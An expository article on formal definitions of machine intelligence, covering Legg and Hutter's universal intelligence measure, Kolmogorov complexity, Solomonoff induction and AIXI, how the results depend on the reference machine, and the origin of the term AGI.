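# Formal definitions of intelligence, task-specific AI systems and the distance to general capability

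## What do intelligence, goals and environments mean when the subject is a machine?

Neither psychology nor artificial intelligence (AI) has a standard definition of intelligence. For decades this did AI little harm, because a program built for one task, such as chess, could be judged by how well it did that task. It began to matter when researchers tried to build systems for almost any task and needed a way to measure their progress. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the machine learning theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure for any machine that can take in information and act on it. The best-known systems of the following years each mastered only a game, a family of games or one scientific problem, such as predicting the shape of a protein or next week's weather. The language models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and researchers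 disagree about how far such models are from general capability, meaning competence across roughly the full range of tasks that people can do or learn.

### An agent in a maze

Suppose a maze has three junctions, like one the University of Washington uses in teaching. The entrance leads to junction A, where a left turn leads to junction B and a right turn to junction C. B and C each have a left and a right exit. B's right exit leads to a prize worth 1, C's left exit leads to a prize worth 0.4, and the other two exits lead to nothing.

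A program that has to get through a maze is an agent, which in this field means any system that receives observations and chooses actions. Whatever the agent interacts with is its environment. The environment sends the agent an observation, such as that it is at junction A, and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing at its goal. The agent then chooses an action, such as turning left or right, and the environment returns the next observation and reward. Almost any game, test or job fits this loop. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

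A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what has happened so far. "Left at A, then right at B" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every junction. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it in the environment. The first policy has a value of 1. An agent that tosses a coin leaves by each of the four exits a quarter of the time, so the value of that policy is (0 + 1 + 0.4 + 0) / 4, or 0.35. Value can also be calculated from any point onward. The coin-tosser can expect 0.5 from junction B but only 0.2 from junction C, so left is the better turn at A, even though neither turn brings an immediate reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction between reward, which measures immediate performance, and value, which measures long-run performance. Many learning algorithms are mostly methods for estimating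 values.

The timing of rewards can change which agent looks better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but whoever chooses the rate also decides how far ahead the agent should look. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by admitting only environments, such as the maze above, whose total reward can never exceed 1.

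Designers of intelligence tests for machines set goals with numerical rewards, much as animal trainers reward the behaviour they want. Building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language, so explanation fails even with a dog. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the environment sets the goal. If someone moves the large prize from B to C, the agent has a different task. Small changes in the numbers can matter as much as moving the prize. In a grid maze from the University of Illinois, each ordinary square subtracts 0.04 from the agent's reward. If that penalty were much larger, the agent would do best to rush for the high-reward squares, even at the risk of landing on one that subtracts 1. If it were small enough, the agent would have little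 reason to look for them.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of this method. An agent that learns only from rewards has to work out both what the task is and how to do it, and a poor score does not show which of these it failed to do.

### What some seventy definitions have in common

The loop leaves open what intelligence is. To find a definition, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 informal ones in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They vary a good deal. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of judgement and of adapting to circumstances. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

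Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment. It is related to the agent's success at some goal. It also depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments, including ones it could not have known in advance. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They left out reasoning, planning and memory because they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. A machine can therefore count as intelligent even if it succeeds by means people do not have.

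Legg and Hutter's definition is more an interpretation of the definitions they collected than an average of them. Nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers use the word "goal", including Legg and Hutter's own. Only two of the 35 from psychologists use it, and none from dictionaries or expert groups do. Many of the others mention learning, understanding or abstract thought but not success. Legg and Hutter answer that learning and understanding are implicit, since an agent without them would fail in most environments. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it assumes that understanding counts only through what it enables an agent to do. Anyone who rejects that assumption will disagree with the formal measure before any mathematics is introduced.

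### Occam's razor and the length of programs

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to guess, because what it has seen so far always fits more than one explanation. The same problem arises in intelligence tests that ask how the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. Nearly everyone answers 10, on the rule that the *k*th number is 2*k*. But Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. People choose 10 by applying Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

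Occam's razor can mislead. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each, "Yes or no?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the man shoots the player, as he had planned. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whatever the outcome in a particular case. They therefore define value as the expected total reward rather than the reward from a single run.

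Using Occam's razor in a formula requires a numerical measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A string of a trillion digits from coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, and the shortest way to produce it is to store it whole.

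Most strings are random in this sense. *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (Nannen, 2003) shows this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n* bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language used to measure it. A universal computer can imitate any other if it has a suitable interpreter, so changing the reference machine adds at most the length of that interpreter, and this limit is the same for every string. A few thousand extra bits are negligible for a string of a trillion random digits but can outweigh everything else for a string of twenty bits, so the choice of machine matters most for the simplest objects. Some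 universal machines are unsuitable. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes one that runs a program only if its text appears twice in a row. It can still compute anything, but it doubles the complexity of every string.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Running every program shorter than the string to see which ones print it doesn't work, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all of those that don't. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a shorter proof, based on an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be named in under twenty words". If a program could compute complexity, a few more lines would let it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a billion bits. The whole program might be a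 million bits long. It would then print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction, so no program that computes complexity can exist.

One can approximate the length of the shortest program that prints a string by running all the candidate programs for a limited time, noting the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far, then repeating with more time. Vitányi shows that this estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but that there is no general way to tell when it has. A file compressor such as zip also gives a rough upper bound.

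An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates its observations and rewards. The three-junction maze needs only a few lines of code, while a faithful simulation of a city would need many more. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's value over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight.

### Task-specific systems and the term AGI

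A task-specific system is built or trained to do well in one environment or one narrow family of environments. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed overnight, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A general system would cope with the change, and with tasks unrelated to chess. The difference is one of degree. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

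The general kind of AI is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term's first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which the physicist Mark Gubrud warned of an arms race driven by molecular manufacturing and advanced AI. He meant systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for people at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations" that requires intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it broader than the original. Gubrud was thinking of machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, and he did not require them to be conscious or to have any ability those jobs do not need.

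Legg coined the term "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing that Gubrud's paper had already used it. Burnell and colleagues date Legg's coinage to 2001, while Goertzel remembers it as 2002 or so. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", too provocative, so Legg suggested the new term. Goertzel did not love it, but "strong AI", the phrase then in use, also had drawbacks. It implied that all other AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also recalled the *g* factor, psychologists' name for the common element in people's scores on different mental tests.

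The book's definition requires some self-understanding and autonomy, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition requires that a machine be able to take over the work that people do. A system that could not learn might still meet Gubrud's definition if its makers had built in the necessary skills, but it would not meet the book's.

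### Performance, breadth and the efficiency of learning

People who call a system intelligent may be measuring its performance on one task, the range of tasks it can handle, or how quickly it learns. In the maze, a program with the fixed instruction "left, then right" collects the full prize every time, but it may get nothing in a maze with a different layout. A program that always follows the left-hand wall has more breadth because it gets out of many simple mazes, though it learns nothing from any of them. A third program might do badly in each new maze at first and then improve, and its speed of learning can be measured by the number of runs it needs.

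*Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, has two dimensions, performance and breadth, and Burnell and colleagues describe it as requiring systems to be high on both. Their own framework lists learning as a separate faculty. Psychologists have long had to choose between measuring current performance and measuring learning. Most standard intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static, meaning that they measure which problems a person can solve on the day. A person with great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on them. A dynamic test sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each and tracks the improvement. Such tests are expensive with people, because the examiner has to act as a teacher and may introduce bias, but with machines a program can do the examiner's job. ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026),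 is a dynamic test that uses unfamiliar environments and gives no instructions.

Speed alone is not enough to judge a learner. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child learns quickly and the adult makes fewer mistakes. They argue that solving a hard problem at once is often a matter of experience, while solving it after unlimited trial and error takes hardly any intelligence. Skill-acquisition efficiency accounts for this by measuring how much competence at new tasks a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two programs both master a new maze on their tenth run, but the first has practised on a million similar mazes and the second has never seen one, the second is the more efficient learner even though their scores are equal.

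## How does the Legg–Hutter formula measure intelligence, and which agent would score highest?

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence gives each agent a single number, a weighted sum of its values in different environments.

### Value in one environment

The theory describes an agent only by its policy π, which gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's internal workings do not matter, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard also counts as an agent. An environment μ gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in the same way. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.

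The coin-guessing game illustrates the cap on total reward. With two fair coins, a guess of "one head" is right half the time, and a guess of "none" or "two" is right a quarter of the time. If the game paid a dollar for every correct guess and never ended, the total reward would have no limit, so the game would not qualify. It would qualify if the prize were 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, because the prizes add up to 1. A player who always guesses one head would then have a value of 0.5, and a player who guesses at random would have a value of 1/3.

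The cap replaces discounting, which keeps an endless sum of rewards finite but also determines how much a later reward counts. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away, so the agent has little reason to plan much more than 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

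Long-run averages can also fail to show which agent did better. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) compare an agent that always acts at random with one that earns nothing for 100 rounds, plays perfectly until round 5,000 and then acts at random. Their averages are equal in the long run, although the second agent's expected total is 2,400 higher.

Because the total reward in an environment can never exceed 1, the sum is finite without any discounting, and each environment can spread its reward over time differently. One might give most of its reward in the first few steps, and another might give nothing for a million steps and then a reward of 1. How much early and late rewards count in the formula still depends on the weights it gives to environments with different reward schedules.

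Legg and Hutter defend the cap against the objection that the real world has none. They argue that the universe itself does not provide rewards. Something has to interpret its state as good or bad for the agent, as when a person feels pain on touching something hot, and the cap applies to that interpretation. A more accurate model would separate the agent, the environment and the goal system, but they include the goal system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

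### Adding up the environments

Legg and Hutter limit the collection to environments whose probabilities a program can calculate. Most conceivable environments have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and they contain little structure for an agent to learn. The permitted environments can still involve chance. A very short program can state that heads and tails each have a probability of one half, even though no program can predict a series of fair coin tosses. Known physics also meets the requirement, since quantum and chaotic systems are computable in principle, though they can be extremely hard to compute.

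Infinitely many environments remain, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Every additional bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The theory uses a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, as Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Since an agent's value in each environment is also at most 1, every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

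The whole formula, with the Greek letter Υ (upsilon) for universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

The value measures performance in each environment, and the sum over environments accounts for breadth. Learning speed counts indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards it may never recover. Computing time does not count, so an agent that takes a century to choose each action can score as well as one that chooses instantly.

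Some critics have argued that the "no free lunch" theorem makes any such measure impossible. According to the theorem, all methods do equally well when their results are averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter point out that their formula gives some problems more weight than others, so one agent can outscore another by doing well on those problems.

### A specialist and a generalist

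Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. A specialist scores a perfect 1.0 in the 20-bit environment and 0.1 in the other two. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.075 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.003125 | 0.01875 |
| 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000057 |
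| Total | | about 0.016 | about 0.094 |

The generalist scores six times as high as the specialist. The specialist's perfect result in the hardest-to-describe environment adds less than a millionth to its total. Raising its value in the 3-bit environment from 0.1 to 0.100008 would have added as much. With realistic programs, the contribution would be far smaller. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹.

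In a collection this small, a specialist can outscore a generalist. An agent with a value of 0.8 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the others would score 0.1, more than the generalist. This is harder in the full sum, because the weight is spread over many environments and an agent that scores in only a few of them misses most of the available score.

### How Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents

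Υ cannot be calculated exactly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Legg and Hutter instead reason about which of several agents would score higher.

Legg and Hutter begin with an agent that chooses every action at random. It collects some reward, since certain environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. They consider it the lowest-scoring agent apart from those that try to do badly.

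Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. It has a very high value in chess, but chess has a small weight, and its value is low in every other environment because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter never compare Deep Blue directly with the random agent.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a simple table learner. This agent records each observation, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the highest estimated next reward 90% of the time and a random action 10% of the time. It would play chess very badly, but Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue because it can learn basic regularities in a wide range of environments, while Deep Blue misses even trivial ones. By the same reasoning, a task-specific system scores low however well it does its task.

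The table learner also has limitations. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can go up or down, sees nothing, and earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the table learner cannot relate its current action to its last one. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

In Legg and Hutter's playground example, an agent needs to look ahead as well as remember. At the bottom of a slide, it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After a climb it slides down, earning at least five times as much as it would by resting twice. Both table learners consider only the next reward, so they mostly stay at the bottom. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards chooses to climb, and Legg and Hutter rank it above both table learners.

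These rankings match most people's intuitions, but Legg and Hutter support them with plausible reasoning rather than full proofs. An agent that remembers two rounds may not always outscore one that remembers a single round, because its larger table takes longer to fill. Where rewards shrink over time, it may lose more in the early rounds than it later gains. Legg and Hutter say only that the agent with more memory does better "in general". They also leave open where people would rank. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people on this measure.

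### Why the weight follows complexity and not difficulty

The formula weights environments by their complexity, although weighting them by difficulty might seem more natural. A complex environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is always the maximum whatever the agent does. It is complex because only a long program can generate it, but easy because an agent that does nothing succeeds. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

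An environment can also be simple to describe but difficult to succeed in. A short program can multiply two large prime numbers, show the agent the product and give a reward if the agent names the two primes. Finding them may take enormous effort, yet the environment has low complexity and so a fairly large weight. An agent can therefore raise its score by solving hard problems as well as trivial ones.

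Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because of how they use Occam's razor. An agent compares hypotheses about the environment, not about which policy would work in it. To reward agents for applying the razor correctly, at least on average, the formula has to give more weight to environments with simple descriptions.

### Solomonoff induction

The agent with the highest possible score must make the best use of such hypotheses. Hutter took the method for this from Solomonoff, who had worked out how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it.

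Solomonoff induction learns only by eliminating programs whose output disagrees with the data. It gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−length) and predicts what comes next by adding up the weights of the programs that predict each possibility. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and a 35-bit program prints the polynomial series 2, 4, 6, 8, 58. Both programs fit the first four numbers, but the shorter one has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight, so the prediction is almost certainly 10. If the next number is 58, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one determines later predictions.

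Hutter gives a short proof that this works for any sequence of bits that a program can generate. The shortest program for the sequence has K bits, so Solomonoff's method gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K) before seeing any of it. That probability is also the product of the probabilities that the method gives to the correct bit at each step. An endless product can stay above 2^(−K) only if nearly all of its factors are close to 1, so the method must soon be predicting almost every bit with confidence. In figures, if pₜ is the probability of the correct bit at step *t*, then

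Σ (1 − pₜ)² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K

where ln 2 is about 0.69. For a sequence with a complexity of 100 bits the limit is about 35. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability below one half, it uses up more than a quarter of a point, so this can happen at most 138 times, even if the sequence goes on forever. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, the error is also below 1/*t* at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, so learning is fast in practice as long as the sequence is not too complex.

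Solomonoff extended the result to sequences that involve chance. The fair comparison is then with an informed predictor, which knows the true probabilities from the start. His theorem shows that the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared distance between the two sets of predictions. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this theorem as the key justification for the method. Hutter adds a limit on mistakes. If the true distribution has a complexity of 100 bits and the informed predictor is expected to make 100,000 errors, Solomonoff's method is expected to make at most about 5,400 more. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computing time is ignored.

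The theorem assumes only that some program can calculate the true probabilities. A different reference machine changes the limit on errors by a constant, and according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. The choice still affects early predictions, and no computer can carry out the method exactly. Critics object to both problems, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) treats as well known.

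### AIXI

A predictor watches, whereas an agent acts, and its actions change what it sees next. AIXI is Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction to agents. The name joins "AI" to "xi", the Greek letter ξ that he uses for Solomonoff's mixture of programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. In round *k*, the agent chooses the action

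aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *m* is the agent's last round, and the braces show what each maximum or sum runs over. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- **Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))** is the prediction. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, return exactly the observations and rewards in question, both those the agent has already received and the future ones under consideration. It gives the weight of one possible future.
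- **(rₖ + … + rₘ)** is the total reward that the agent would collect in that future, from now until the end of its life.
- **Σ{oₘrₘ} and the other sums over observations and rewards** average over everything the environment might return, with likelier responses counting more.
- **max{aₘ} and the other maximums** assume that the agent will choose the best action available at each later round.
- **arg max{aₖ}** picks the current action that leads to the highest average.

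The maximums and sums alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it has to choose the next. This makes AIXI explore without any special instruction. Suppose it has two levers, and only two programs still fit its experience. In both, the first lever always gives a reward of 0.3. In a 10-bit program the second lever always gives 0, and in a 12-bit program it always gives 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns a 20% chance to the second lever giving 1. With one round left, it pulls the first lever, since 0.3 is more than the 0.2 it expects from the second. With ten rounds left, pulling the first lever every time would give a total of 3. Trying the second lever once has a 20% chance of leading to a total of 10 and an 80% chance of leaving nine rounds at 0.3, or 2.7. The expected total is 4.16, which is more than 3, so AIXI tries the second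 lever.

Legg and Hutter show that AIXI has the highest universal intelligence (Υ) of any agent. Υ is the weighted sum of an agent's values in each environment, which equals its average reward over a weighted mixture of those environments. AIXI maximises that average, so no agent can score higher if AIXI and Υ use the same environments and weights. This result is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

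Apart from the reference machine, the main choice left is how far ahead AIXI should look. Hutter shows with an example that an unlimited horizon can leave an agent with no reward at all. The agent earns nothing while it works, but its work entitles it to a paid holiday that grows with the square of the days worked, so 10 days of work earn 100 days of holiday and 20 days earn 400. An agent that lives for 110 days works for ten and then receives 100 days of reward. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops to collect any reward. An agent that knew the rules from the start would do the same, so the problem does not come from AIXI's predictions. Hutter discusses several ways of limiting the horizon, including one in which the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived.

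### What Hutter proved about AIXI

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies in part to AIXI. As AIXI gains experience, its predictions about the consequences of the actions it takes approach the true probabilities. Hutter notes that this does not ensure good decisions, because choosing well also requires accurate predictions about actions the agent has not taken. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to a trap may never open it, and so never correct the belief.

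In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved two further results for agents that plan with a weighted mixture of environments, as AIXI does. The first is that such an agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so an agent that did better somewhere and worse nowhere would have a higher weighted sum, but the mixture agent has the highest possible sum. The result needs no conditions on the environments. Hutter also derived a stronger version, in which any weighted gain in some environments comes with at least as large a weighted loss in others. In the three-environment example, an agent that does worse than the best mixture agent only in the 20-bit environment, by 0.1, can gain less than a millionth in the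 3-bit environment.

Pareto optimality is still a weak property, which Hutter calls necessary but not sufficient for an optimal agent. It allows another agent to do far better than AIXI in any particular environment. A chess program that knows the rules from the start will beat AIXI at chess until AIXI learns to play.

The other result concerns whether the agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward per round approaches the best possible average in every environment of a given class. No policy can achieve this for all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows this with two environments in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and action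 1 does in the other. An agent that can't tell them apart will fail completely in one of them, however intelligent it is.

Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, then so is the agent that plans with a mixture of the environments in that class. Such a policy exists for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and some policy can keep returning to every state, so no mistake is permanent. To show this, Hutter describes a policy that acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works and then follows the best policy for that estimate. In a life of a million rounds, it would act at random for roughly 10,000 of them.

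This theorem applies to an agent whose mixture contains only environments in that class. AIXI does not meet this condition because its mixture contains all computable environments, including the heaven and hell pair. Legg and Hutter write that AIXI itself converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, but in a later survey Hutter attributes self-optimization to "a variant" of AIXI, a more cautious claim that fits the theorem better.

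There is also no general guarantee that AIXI learns quickly. Hutter considers environments in which one complicated action is correct and all others earn nothing. If there are about a million possible actions, so that specifying one takes 20 bits, any agent may have to try nearly all of them. For a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, by contrast, Solomonoff's method gives the correct bit less than even odds at most 27 times. The gap arises because a predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, while an agent learns only that its action was wrong. Hutter notes that the limit on later errors would be much smaller if the agent's early experience already contained most of the information about the environment, but he assumes this without proving it.

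Hutter's broadest claim, that AIXI is "universally optimal" and no other program could learn significantly faster, is therefore a conjecture. In his 2012 survey he still described the proofs as partial and wanted stronger ones. He also pointed out that a robot controlled by AIXI would have to learn to see, move and understand language from nothing, and that without a teacher to guide it at first, it would run out of battery.

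No such robot can exist, because the sum over programs in AIXI's equation is uncomputable, as Kolmogorov complexity is. Even if the weights were available, averaging over every possible future would take far too long, so a working agent can only approximate AIXI.

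## Does the formula measure what people mean by general intelligence?

Even if someone could calculate universal intelligence (Υ) exactly, the result would depend on the reference machine, which is the programming language that determines how long each environment's program is.

### Changing the reference machine

In the earlier example with three environments, the generalist outscored the specialist because the specialist's one good environment took 20 bits to describe. Nothing prevents a programmer from designing a language in which a single bit runs that environment. If the other two environments still take 3 and 5 bits, the scores become:

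| Environment | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (formerly 20) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.075 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.003125 | 0.01875 |
| Total | | about 0.52 | about 0.39 |

The specialist now wins, although neither agent behaves any differently.

Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity of any object, which hardly matters for a long string. But Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so the added bits change an environment's weight by a fixed factor. Here a difference of 19 bits multiplies one environment's weight by 524,288. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine can change how agents compare, but they also listed objectivity as one of the measure's properties.

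### The dogmatic prior

The reference machine also determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has any experience. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor.

Their construction starts from any computable policy, such as always pulling the first of two levers. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. Finally, they create what they call a dogmatic prior by choosing a reference machine that gives this environment far more weight than the usual mixture, for example a hundred times as much.

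In the earlier lever example, AIXI tried the second lever because it expected a total of 4.16 from it, against 3 from the first. With the dogmatic prior, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to being punished for trying the second lever, which reduces the expected total from that lever to about 0.04. The expected total from the first is still 3, so AIXI never tries the second.

Experience does not correct the mistake, because as long as AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations and their relative weights stay the same. AIXI has a reason to depart from the policy only when it expects almost nothing from continuing (in this example, less than 1% of the maximum reward).

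Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some machine makes AIXI imitate it almost perfectly. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI predicts worse than a coin flip. They also change the measure while leaving AIXI as it is. If 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A suitable machine can bring even an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

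Solomonoff induction does not have this weakness, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

AIXI's Pareto optimality does not help either, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival did at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two would have to choose different actions after some shared history. But some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever for the policy's action and nothing for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

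Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Since Hutter co-wrote both papers, this amounts to retracting the claim of objectivity. Υ is still meaningful, because every agent has a definite score once people agree on a machine. Leike and Hutter also prove only that bad machines exist, and they call the ones they constructed unnatural.

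One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine is used. To achieve this, it must take actions that are, by its own estimates, extremely harmful or dangerous. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts its own future reward directly and acts at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of the optimum, provided its hypotheses include the true one. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in all environments for margins below a quarter.

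These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve BayesExp's kind of optimality by walking into a trap where its actions no longer matter. Extra exploration also doesn't change the measure, so the agent's Υ still depends on the reference machine.

### Choosing a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Joel Veness later tested one simple machine, the first they tried, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher on this machine and on slightly modified versions of it, which they called a single data point.

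A limit on complexity would have to be tight to exclude dogmatic priors. With a threshold of 1%, a program written for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, but this description can be short if the policy is simple, such as always pulling one lever.

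Markus Müller looked for a natural machine mathematically. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and asked which machines would turn up most often in the long run. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process has no stable long-run distribution. One could instead require short interpreters to and from a reference machine, but people would first have to agree on that machine.

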